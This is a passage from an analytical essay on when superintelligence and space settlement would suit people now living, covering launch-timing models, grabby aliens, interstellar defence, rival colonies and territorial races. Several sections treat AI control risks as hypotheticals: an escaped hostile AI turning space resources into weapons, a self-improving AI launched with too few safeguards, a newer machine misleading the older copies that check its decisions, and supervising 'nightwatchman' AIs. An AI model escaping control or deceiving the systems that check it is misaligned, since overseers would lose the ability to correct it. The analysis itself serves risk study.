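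These waiting times may well be too short. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of 8.2 billion. The model's rate of one in 40 is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining years, although most will come in old age. With a death rate of 0.76 per cent a year, the formula puts the best launch point at a risk of about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait would be 11 years instead of 8 months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since everyone would be getting older in the meantime, but the model clearly overstates the loss of life from waiting the first few years.

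### Old people and young people

The best date also depends on how long the person choosing expects to live. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. By the same formula, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want a launch after about 4 months, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait almost 13 years. Even that may be too soon for a healthy 20-year-old, whose risk of dying this year is as low as the risk the model assumes after a successful launch.

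Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the preferred date earlier. Someone who thinks a life is more or less complete at 70 would prefer a later date. Bostrom suspects this view comes from the illness and loneliness people now associate with old age, which good enough medicine would remove.

### Do people want only longer and better lives?

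Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey evidence, but his objection points to a gap in the models, which include people's well-being and largely leave out what else they want. Häggström's own concern for future generations, for example, is not counted. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

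Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that the models leave out people's desire for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. On consent, he said that people can study what a choice would do for them without settling who should make it.

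Bostrom argues that love for children is a reason to wait, but love for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two roughly cancel out. This works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover children someone hopes to have or the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom accepts that this wish would need a separate analysis.

Another commenter estimated what would happen if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the launch would move from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of catastrophe would drop from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

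Whether people care that much is disputed. One participant in the discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another answered that practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Neither argument is conclusive, but the concern could move the date by a decade without dominating people's lives. An AI serving living people would have to take it into account because it is part of what they want.

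Another objection to the 97 per cent threshold is that, judged by average lifespan, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that average lifespan would rise, and it does not account for how the gains and losses are distributed.

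For space settlement, it matters most that people want the medicine superintelligence could bring, and that they may be able to get it another way. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline slowed by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. In the forum discussion, he added that the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people became safe both individually and collectively.

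### The price of a year's delay

On the total view, waiting a year loses the three galaxies that move out of reach in that time, or one part in five billion of the total. Ord sees no real reason to rush, because a year's wait would be worth it if it raised the chance of a successful departure by that much. Delay starts to matter much only at around a billion years, which would lose 20 per cent. Unused starlight adds to the loss. Bostrom's 2003 estimate that a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of ten million years implies a yearly loss of about one part in a billion.

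Living people can apply the same test by asking how much a year's delay would have to lower their chance of losing everything. Until there is a cure for ageing, a year's delay in finding one means about 62 million more deaths, or one person in 130. To be worthwhile, the delay would therefore have to lower that chance by roughly 1 in 130.

After the cure, about 6 million people would still die each year from accidents and other causes, at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,400. Backups could save most of them if people could run as simulations. The first few copies could be kept in the Solar System, so this is a reason to hurry with uploading and building nearby sites, but not with voyages to other galaxies.

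Once people have those backups, a delay only postpones extra resources. Suppose someone already has a share of the Sun, and settling stars 100 light years away would raise their yearly well-being by a tenth. On the logarithmic curve, this is like having about twenty times as much energy. At half the speed of light, the benefit takes 300 years to arrive, including the time for a signal to reach home. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, everything they have at home is worth 100 years of their present well-being, and the distant stars add about half a year. Launching a year later loses 1 per cent of that half year, or roughly two days, which is as bad for them as a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing everything.

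| What starts a year late | What the delay costs | Extra safety that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for ageing | 62 million lives | 1 in 130 |
| The first backups, after the cure | 6 million lives | 1 in 1,400 |
| Settling stars 100 light years away | about two days of well-being per person | 1 in 20,000 |
| All settlement, on the total view | three galaxies | 1 in 5 billion |

Someone who holds the total view should therefore be far more patient about leaving than living people are about any of the first three.

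### When impatience speeds up settlement

In the example of the distant stars, the cost of a year's delay, as a share of everything the person has at home, is

g × ρ × e^(−ρT),

where g is the proportional gain in yearly well-being (a tenth), ρ is the discount rate and T is the time before the benefit arrives (300 years). Raising the discount rate increases ρ but reduces e^(−ρT), so it can make people either more or less eager to start.

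| Discount rate | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 1 in 103,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 13,500 |
| 0.33 per cent | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 per cent | 1 in 2.7 million |

A very patient person loses little by waiting, since they will get the benefit eventually and expect to enjoy it for a very long time. A very impatient person has little interest in anything 300 years away. Delay matters most to people whose discount rate is 1/T, or about a third of 1 per cent when T is 300 years. Greater impatience makes people want expansion to begin sooner up to that rate, and later beyond it.

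For a more distant target, the turning point comes at a lower discount rate and the greatest possible loss from delay is smaller. A benefit from the Andromeda galaxy would take 7.5 million years to arrive. If it also raised yearly well-being by a tenth, the loss from a year's delay would be at most about 1 part in 200 million at any discount rate.

Improving technology gives people another reason to wait. If ships are getting faster, people who leave a year later will arrive sooner whenever the delay shortens the journey by more than a year. For a 200-year journey, this requires speed to improve by just over half a per cent a year. For the 5-million-year journey to Andromeda, slightly more than one part in five million a year is enough. People who are in no danger could reasonably wait until ships could hardly be made any faster.

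### What would happen first

Living people would therefore want medicine first, along with whatever AI it requires, as soon as the risks of that AI were low enough. They should also want nearby infrastructure built early. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors would take 31 years to build, and at a discount rate of 1 per cent, a benefit that far off keeps 73 per cent of its value. On the logarithmic curve, gaining a share of the Sun's energy would also improve present life much more than a later twentyfold increase in that share. The first backup sites should be built early too.

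Nearby stars could follow over the next centuries, but most people would have little reason to hurry towards other galaxies and might never go. If someone with a discount rate of 1 per cent sees no point in launching towards Andromeda today, they will see no more reason to do so in a million years, unless the journey by then requires almost no resources. Someone who holds the total view could also wait a million years, but would still want to go then.

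People with linear preferences would be in much more of a hurry. Even at a 1 per cent discount rate, the surrounding stars are together worth as much as thousands of nearby ones, so nearly all the value of these people's future lies in settlement. Each year of delay loses about 1 per cent of that value, slightly more than the 0.76 per cent of people who die each year without a cure for ageing. But they would be in a hurry to reach only the stars within a few hundred light years.

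Other people might hurry because they expected a rival to claim the stars first. They might also hurry if they faced a danger at home that only distance could protect them from, since they would remain exposed until they had a distant refuge.

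## Security: expanding to keep threats away, and staying small to avoid creating them

Someone who expects to live for a billion years has a reason to care who else is settling space. Another civilisation could claim the nearby galaxies and then threaten people in the Milky Way. Settling those galaxies first might keep it at a distance, but settlements far from home could become enemies. Concern for security can therefore lead people to expand or to stay where they are, depending on which danger they think is greater.

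### How soon another civilisation might arrive

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when humanity's descendants would meet another expanding civilisation. Its three-parameter model describes "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they take over and keep others like humanity from arising there.

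One is the number of "hard steps", n, that life has to pass on the way to a grabby civilisation. A step is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all n steps by time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On the rare planets where life succeeds, each hard step takes the same time on average, and so does the period left over at the end. Earth's habitable period for complex life is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives about five periods, which are four steps and the time left over. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which by the same reasoning suggests about twelve steps. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

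Another parameter sets how common grabby civilisations are. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the present is a typical time for such a civilisation to begin, whether or not humanity ever becomes one.

The model's remaining parameter is the speed at which grabby civilisations spread. In the model, they already control between a third and a half of the universe when a typical new one begins. If they spread slowly, their light would arrive long before they did, and astronomers would see altered regions much bigger in the sky than the full Moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light, so few people would ever see them coming. Since astronomers see no altered regions, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light.

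| Chance of having met another civilisation | Half of light speed, n = 6 | Three quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25 per cent | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75 per cent | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

These times assume that humanity's descendants also expand and meet the other civilisations halfway. If our descendants stayed at home, the wait would be roughly twice as long. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations that meet would fight or agree on a border.

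The main evidence for the model is that it explains why humans appeared so early. Many small stars will shine hundreds of times as long as the Sun. If their planets are habitable and life has to pass several hard steps, nearly all civilisations should appear long after today. Grabby civilisations would prevent those later ones from appearing by filling the universe first.

This evidence depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, a problem Tristan Cook examined in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). The self-indication assumption favours theories that predict more observers in humanity's position, and it makes it almost certain that humanity's descendants could meet many grabby civilisations. The self-sampling assumption instead has people reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist.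 Cook's version makes it about 85 per cent likely that there are no grabby civilisations to meet, unless planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, in which case there probably are some.

The hard steps are also in dispute. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites a 2025 critique by Mills and colleagues, who argue that these steps may have had to wait for changes in the Earth's environment and need not have been unlikely. Kipping's own model leaves the steps out. Its inputs are the rate at which galaxies produce self-spreading technology, the speed at which the technology spreads, and the earliest date it could have started. If it could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, one galaxy in a million producing it would be enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one in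 a billion would be enough.

The filled fraction of the universe is 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ (lambda) is the rate and k depends on the speed and the starting date. Kipping assumes that civilisations like humanity's arise in proportion to λ, and only in the unfilled part. Their number is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when kλ = 1 and 63 per cent of the universe is full. The self-indication assumption therefore suggests that more than half of the universe is already full, a somewhat larger share than in Hanson and colleagues' model. Kipping gets this result without assuming any hard steps. Kipping does not extend the model into the future, so it gives no date for a first meeting.

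Ivliev questions the estimate of speed. If machines can expand without making visible changes, an ordinary-looking sky is weak evidence about whether anyone is on the way. This would hardly change the expected wait, because the time until a meeting in Hanson and colleagues' model does not depend on speed, and slower civilisations would have to be closer together.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that humanity's existence is evidence about how common civilisations are, and that humanity is probably not alone in the observable universe, though it may be alone in the Milky Way. But other civilisations are not necessarily expanding, and most of the observable universe is already out of reach.

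There may well be aliens, but they are probably hundreds of millions of years away, and few living people would have much to lose by then. Suppose someone has a constant yearly risk, m, of dying from other causes, and that aliens will certainly kill them if they are still alive after T years. The aliens then reduce the person's expected remaining life by a share e^(−mT). If T is a billion years and m is one in 100 million, that share is about one part in 22,000. If m is one in ten billion, it is 90 per cent. Aliens would therefore be worth much attention only once people had made themselves extraordinarily safe from everything else. *Space settlement and the time of perils* describes a similar point by the philosopher David Thorstad, that removing one threat to humanity achieves little while the others remain.

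### Attack and defence across space

If aliens did come, a belt of settled galaxies might give people earlier warning, more material for defence and neighbours they had chosen. How much this would help depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin sets out the case for the defenders, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He imagines a war between two civilisations with equally advanced technology, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda.

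The attackers could combine the light of many stars into a laser beam of 10³⁵ watts, which would deliver the 10³² joules needed to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. The beam would give no warning, since nothing travels faster than light. But the attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second during those five million years, it could end up about a thousand times as far from its expected position as the Earth is from the Sun. Planets and stars are much easier to hit because their orbits are predictable.

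Fast projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but they give defenders time to react. If a projectile travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light passes a sensor r light years from home, the sensor's signal reaches home r × (1/v − 1) years before the projectile.

| Distance of the sensor | Warning at 50 per cent of light speed | At 90 per cent | At 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 100 years | 11 years | 1 year |
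| 1,000 light years | 1,000 years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Defenders can use lasers to blind a projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course instead of destroying it. A projectile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light will miss by 35,000 kilometres, nearly three times the width of the Earth, if it is pushed sideways by one metre per second while still a light year away. The push takes far less energy than launching the projectile did.

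An invasion fleet would be even easier to stop. It would have to slow down, which could take thousands of years and would send bright exhaust towards the defenders, warning them of the attack. When it arrived, the defenders would have all their industry close by, while the fleet's own supplies would be millions of light years away.

Wiblin concludes that conquering a well-prepared galaxy would use up more than it gained, so whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. He makes an exception for attackers who value destruction for its own sake. Some physical threats might also defeat any defence. Hanson and colleagues mention that a civilisation could set off vacuum decay, if that is possible, and sensors and lasers would not help against it.

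The defenders' advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars. If an attacker about four light years away fired a beam, its information about the target would be only eight or nine years old when the beam arrived. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would by then be only about 270,000 kilometres from its expected position, less than the distance to the Moon. Defenders would have less than six months' warning of a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light.

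Defenders also have to be spread out and mobile. Wiblin suggests taking stars apart and dividing their hydrogen among billions of habitats on irregular orbits. A swarm of collectors around the Sun would otherwise suit living people very well, but it is a fixed target. Living people could move backup copies of themselves into irregular orbits long before settling other stars. Wiblin thinks they could do this within 1,000 years and sees little danger before then, since nobody has attacked the Earth in the past billion years.

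Small sensors could warn of an attack, so the need for warning alone would not justify settling anything. Extra material for defence could matter more. If stopping an attack takes a hundredth of the energy needed to launch it, a civilisation that fills the Milky Way could hold off attackers who control a hundred galaxies of the same size. With only 45 stars, about as many as people would want for backups, it could hold off attackers with just 4,500. Such attackers might not bother with so small a prize, but they could settle the rest of the Milky Way, and defence is harder against close neighbours.

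This gives people who expect to be alive when aliens arrive a good reason to claim their own galaxy, but a weaker reason to claim others. If defence is as strong as Wiblin thinks, a hostile civilisation in Andromeda poses little threat to a well-prepared Milky Way. If attack is stronger, the outer settlements would also be hard to hold.

People could wait to claim even the Milky Way. At half the speed of light, probes could cross it in about 200,000 years. If a grabby civilisation started 100 million light years away and spread at 90 per cent of the speed of light, people would see it about 11 million years before it arrived. They could therefore leave most of the galaxy empty until they saw another civilisation coming, unless Ivliev is right that expansion may be invisible. In that case, they would have to claim the galaxy in advance or rely on sensors far outside it.

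Someone who holds the total view has slightly more reason to hurry. If aliens would otherwise arrive in a billion years, each year of delay reduces the territory that humanity's descendants could hold by about three parts in a billion. This is about fifteen times the loss from the expansion of space, and it counts as a loss only if the aliens would make worse use of the territory.

### An enemy from home

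*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a threat that could arrive much sooner. If the AI systems that protect people answer to governments or companies with no interest in settling space, a hostile AI that escapes from Earth could use the unclaimed material in space to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or to steer a large asteroid into Earth. Under the essay's proposed rule of minimum defence, if more resources can produce a decisive weapon, defenders must control enough of them to beat any weapon someone could build from the rest.

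Taken literally, this rule has no stopping point, because there are always more unclaimed stars. But a weapon is less useful the farther away it is and the longer it takes to build. An escaped AI on an asteroid could threaten the Earth within years, while one that fled to another galaxy would be much less dangerous to people who had prepared. A commenter on the essay argues that huge, thin structures in space are easy to break, so defenders on Earth might have the advantage at first. They would lose it if the other side began collecting a large part of the Sun's energy.

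Of the security reasons for expansion, this one should matter most to living people because they could be the victims. It is a reason to take control of the Solar System early and monitor nearby stars. But the machines sent to keep watch could themselves become the enemy the essay describes. In the paper on aggressively expanding civilisations, Olson notes that expansion could begin by accident if someone switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and too few safeguards.

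### When settlements become rivals

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that colonising the Solar System would make a catastrophe more likely. People who can steer asteroids away from the Earth can also steer them towards it, and colonies on different worlds may grow apart until they no longer trust one another. He favours using space to protect the Earth but opposes large-scale colonisation.

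In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres applies a similar argument to settling other star systems. Settlers would adapt their bodies and minds to different environments and develop different values. No common government could keep the peace over such distances. Each colony would know that others might be able to destroy it, so even a colony that wanted peace might attack first out of fear.

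Ćirković, who had earlier argued that advanced civilisations would stay compact, replied that Torres's picture of constant conflict is unpersuasive and that settling space is humanity's only long-term option. Another reply, based on Wiblin's reasoning, is that fear is a poor reason to attack someone if the attack will probably fail. This works well for colonies in different galaxies but less well for those around neighbouring stars, especially while the first colonies are being built. People would still live on planets and have few defences then, so a first strike would be most likely to succeed.

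The speed of light also makes it hard to supervise a colony. If a colony r light years away starts building weapons, people at home find out r years later, and a ship travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light takes another r/v years to get there. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors would take 31 years to build. A ship travelling at half the speed of light could arrive before a colony finished such a swarm only if the colony was within about 10 light years, and fewer than 20 stars are that close. The home government could still punish a more distant colony for rebelling, but it could not stop the colony from gaining the power of a star first.

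This changes the number of backup sites people should want. Suppose each site has a chance µ of being lost in any century, as before, and also a chance h of turning on all the others and destroying them. With N sites, the chance of losing everything in a century is about

µᴺ + N × h.

Adding a site reduces the first term by µᴺ × (1 − µ) but adds h to the second. With µ at 1 per cent and h at one in a million, three sites are best, and the total risk is about four in a million per century. If h were one in a trillion, six would be best. A billion sites would be disastrous in either case, unless distance or good defences made h much smaller for the sites further away. A site that stores people's minds but can't build weapons or launch ships would have a much lower h than a colony with its own industry.

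### Outposts with fixed goals

People might avoid rebellion by putting machines whose goals never change in charge of their outposts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as humans would make this possible. They think people could perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of goals, and that institutions run by AI could pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

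Keeping copies makes such preservation possible. Suppose a machine's goals and the rest of its mind take up a petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. In a billion years, a single copy of each bit would flip three or four times on average, leaving nothing readable. The machine could instead keep several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value every day. An error would then survive only if most of the copies of a bit flipped on the same day.

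| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in the petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 900,000 |
| 5 | about 0.00003 |

Copies in separate places would protect against fires and other local accidents. The machine would also have to replace worn-out hardware, since voting among copies doesn't help if they all decay together. The extra copies would take up storage, but only the files that define the machine's goals need so much protection.

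Even if a file is perfectly preserved, a machine may come to act on it differently. If the machine's goals are separate from the rest of its mind, it can learn new things without changing them. But its goals may be spread through everything it has learned, so further learning could change them. Designers could prevent the machine from learning, but then the outpost might be helpless against an enemy it had never met. They could also let the machine learn and have several older copies check its decisions, although a clever enough new version might mislead those copies.

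Error correction would also preserve the designers' mistakes. If they misunderstood what they were asking for, every outpost would pursue the same wrong goal, and none would drift toward the right one by chance. Living people might want to send corrections, but a correction takes a century to travel 100 light years, and anyone who stole the codes that authorize corrections could command the whole network. Making outposts refuse all new orders would prevent this, but it would also make the original mistakes permanent.

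An outpost with a very limited job would be less dangerous. A machine that watches the sky and stores backups needs only a small power supply and no ability to copy itself, so it could do little harm even if its goals changed. But it also couldn't stop an alien fleet, and any outpost strong enough to defend a star system for people at home could also take the system from them.

### What security would fund

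The options for living people are to build no outposts beyond the Solar System, to build outposts run only by obedient machines, or to let people settle wherever they like.

| What people expect | Best policy for security | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and settlers are both likely to rebel, and no aliens will arrive in time to matter | No outposts | One star |
| Machines stay loyal, and no aliens will arrive in time to matter | Backups and sensors without people | Up to a few dozen stars, plus scattered sensors |
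| Machines stay loyal, and people expect to be alive when aliens arrive | Machine outposts throughout the Milky Way, perhaps built only when aliens come into view | Over 100 billion stars |
| Machines cannot be trusted, and aliens seem more dangerous than human settlers | Full settlement | No limit that people at home could enforce |

Having no outposts avoids distant rebellions, but it leaves everyone exposed to whatever could destroy the Solar System and leaves the nearby stars to any AI that escapes. These drawbacks may be small for people with ordinary discount rates, since they can keep many backups around the Sun and care little about what happens in a million years.

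Full settlement is the hardest option to justify on security grounds. Settlers would defend their own homes without orders, and they could invent new defences. They might also be better neighbours than aliens. But a person on Earth would have to accept danger from human colonies within centuries in exchange for less danger from aliens who may never arrive. Defence also works best across the distances between galaxies, and the first colonies would all be much closer than that.

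Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025) points out that if star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever first receives them could keep them indefinitely. Later trades and gifts would depend heavily on that first division. Easy defense would reassure people who had already settled as much as they wanted, but mistakes about whom to send or which machines to trust would be almost impossible to undo.

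If machines can be made loyal, the second row of the table probably fits most living people best. They would want a few dozen stars at most, with sensors further out, and would leave the rest of the galaxy alone for now. They would also have to stop anyone else from sending out colonists or machines, since a single launch could create the rival they were trying to avoid.

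## Rivalry among living principals: claims, status and races for territory

People who would be content with a few dozen stars may still try to claim far more because they want to outrank others, fear what a richer neighbour could do to them, or expect somebody else to take whatever they leave. These motives depend on what other people do, so they could push expansion well past the point where anyone gains from it.

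### Rank

A positional good is something people want more of than others have. Someone with all the energy they could use may still want the largest estate in the galaxy, and how large it has to be depends on the size of the second-largest.

Suppose two collectors compete for prestige, and each would value having all of it as much as the energy of 1,000 stars. Each gets a share of the prestige equal to their share of the total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the one who spends x gains

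1,000 × x/(x + y) − x.

Once each collector uses 250 stars' worth of energy, neither can gain by using more or less. They split the prestige equally, as they would have if each had used a single star's worth, but together they have used up 500 stars. With ten such collectors, the total rises to 900.

The blog essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that advanced AI could make people's economic ranks permanent. If AI does all the work, nobody can get ahead by working or founding a company. If everyone also has equally good AI advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. Claiming territory in space might then be one of the few ways left to move up.

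An agreement could quite easily satisfy collectors who want stars for status, since their ranking would stay the same if each gave up half their stars. Collectors also don't need to settle what they own. A deed to an empty galaxy could bring as much prestige as a deed to an occupied one, if other people respect it.

### Fear of a richer rival

A rival's wealth is more worrying if the rival can turn it into power. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company that seized resources on this scale could outgrow and dominate the others without military action.

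A difference in growth rates could have a similar effect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed AI agreement between the United States and China, gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, since (2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

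A short head start could also matter. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart lasts 31 years, and most of the planet is removed in the last four. A rival who started four years late would end up with less than half as much of Mercury's material as the first builder.

More energy might not guarantee control. In the forum discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant said they would be scared to own a swarm of solar collectors if someone on Earth had a much more intelligent AI. But a government that didn't know whether the collectors or the AI would give it the advantage would probably want both.

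This fear is a reason to compete for the Solar System and perhaps the nearest stars, but a poor reason to compete for other galaxies, because a rival's factories in Andromeda could not affect anyone at home for millions of years.

### First come, first served

Forethought thinks space is reasonably likely to go to whoever grabs it first, a rule it calls "seizers keepers". Under that rule, people lose the option of waiting until a launch takes fewer resources.

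Suppose owning a star is worth 100 units to whoever launches a probe to it. A launch would take 1,000 units today, but this falls by 5 per cent a year. Someone with a discount rate of 1 per cent and no rivals would do best to wait about 80 years, when the launch takes only 16 units. If they have a rival with the same technology, each wants to launch slightly before the other. They can keep moving their launches earlier until about year 45, when a launch takes the full 100 units that the star is worth and whoever gets it gains nothing.

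### A game between two cautious powers

Two powers might end up in a race even if both would prefer to avoid one. Suppose each can either hold back or grab as much as possible. If both hold back, they share the Sun's energy and build a few dozen backup sites together.

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A grabs** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

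A power that grabs territory alone gets 8, not 10, because it spends resources on territory it has little use for and makes an enemy. The power that held back gets nothing because the other can now dominate it. If both grab territory, neither can dominate, but both spend resources on the race.

If A is sure that B will hold back, A should hold back too, since 10 is better than 8. If A is sure that B will grab, A should grab, since 6 is better than 0. If A thinks the chance that B holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p to A and grabbing is worth 8p + 6(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above 75 per cent.

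So A will grab territory if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B wants territory for its own sake, even if B does not. B may reason the same way about A. Bain and Bongiorno found people in every country they studied who wanted as much money as they could get, so this suspicion would not be absurd.

Restraint becomes harder as the number of powers grows, if a single power grabbing territory is enough to ruin those that hold back. Suppose each power has a 5 per cent chance of grabbing regardless. A power facing five others then has a 77 per cent chance that all of them will hold back, which is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. With six others, the chance drops to 74 per cent, and each power does better by grabbing.

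Better information about each other's intentions could prevent a race in these cases, but it would not be enough if a power also cared about rank. If prestige added 3 units to the value of being the only one to grab, raising it to 11, grabbing would be the better choice whatever the other power did.

### What a long race would select for

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers what happens if a race like this goes on for many generations. Settlers land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and send out "seeds" to claim more oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. The settlers differ in what they want, and each settlement makes its own decisions.

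At the frontier, where nearly every oasis is still empty, the number of seeds from one oasis that survive to settle another is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources the settlers have built up, C is what it takes to launch one seed, and A is the number of seeds they must launch for one to survive the journey.

If G is 2, some settlers could leave sooner, with half as many seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would reach the empty oases first. Settlers keep leaving earlier until G falls to 1, when all the growth at each oasis goes into replacing seeds lost on the way. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because settlers with other aims arrive too late to claim anything at the frontier.

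Frontier settlers would also be willing to devote enormous resources to tougher seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving the danger per light year lets one in a million survive. Making each seed twice as tough would therefore be worthwhile even if it took almost a million times the resources.

Even settlers racing for territory may wait before they leave. Hanson finds that if the danger per light year is constant, frontier settlers wait to launch until growth at their oasis starts to slow. By the same reasoning, people would not leave the Solar System in earnest while its economy was still accelerating. The settlers would also leave a lot behind, including starlight and matter that take too long to exploit. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

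Living people would gain almost nothing from such a race, since settlers selected for speed would end up controlling the frontier. But the race might never reach that point. Sandberg points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection can act over many generations. Long-range probes like those he designed with Armstrong involve few generations and use limited resources. He adds that they did not design the probes for the greatest possible speed, so people competing with one another might choose a different design.

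How much they would waste depends heavily on how much dust lies between galaxies. If there were ten times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, launching enough of their fastest probes would take roughly 6 billion years of the Sun's output instead of 2.3 hours. That is longer than the Sun has left before it starts to become a red giant. People without rivals would travel more slowly, because slower probes need far fewer spares, but people in a race might feel they couldn't slow down.

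Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) also says the likely waste is very uncertain. To burn up a star in a race, people would have to extract most of its energy quickly, and nobody knows whether they could.

### If one coalition could enforce an agreement

*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) says that how people's descendants behave in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A coalition that controlled the most capable AI before any probes left could provide that coordination.

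In the game between A and B, the coalition could take away whatever a grabber gained. It could also protect a power that held back while the other grabbed, for example by reserving enough territory to guarantee it 7 units instead of 0. Each power would then do better by holding back whatever the other did. It would get 10 units rather than 8 if the other held back, and 7 rather than 6 if the other grabbed. The powers would have to trust the coalition, but they wouldn't need to trust each other.

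Enforcement has to work across enormous distances. If someone seized an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might prefer to strengthen their own defences than to punish the aggressor. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stays strong enough to overrule everyone else in the colony. It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman and enforce rules against wasteful racing. It could check that people in distant star systems were keeping their agreements.

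This would give the nightwatchmen a great deal of power, and Forethought would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a few narrow rules. Like other machines with fixed goals, they could make a mistake permanent or all share the same flaw. Using several designs would reduce the risk of a shared flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. The nightwatchmen would also have to watch people closely, perhaps by monitoring every large industrial site. Forethought suggests that they could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of contact.

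For living people, effective enforcement would remove most of the reasons to hurry. They could wait 80 years for the cheap launch in the earlier example, and leave a galaxy empty without worrying about who might take it. They would expand only as far as it benefited them, apart from any territory the coalition needed for its security.

People outside the coalition would be less pleased, because they would face exactly the kind of power they had feared. A winner has little reason to share, so any agreement to share has to be binding before anyone wins. Forethought argues that this should be possible, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large stock of resources is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting all of it.

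Such a deal would be easiest to reach among people whose wants level off. On the logarithmic utility curve, a person gains 30.6 units from a share of the Sun. Giving up a fifth of that share would lose them only 0.2 units, while a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing would lose them 6.1 on average. A person with a linear preference would be indifferent between the two losses, so a few people who want as much as possible could hold out for much more than an equal share.

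### What people pay for now

Present spending on space gives a rough check on these motives, and most of it has little to do with settlement. According to The Space Review, SpaceX, which provides most of the world's launch capacity, devoted the overwhelming majority of its 2025 launch schedule to its own Starlink satellites, which provide communications to paying customers on Earth.

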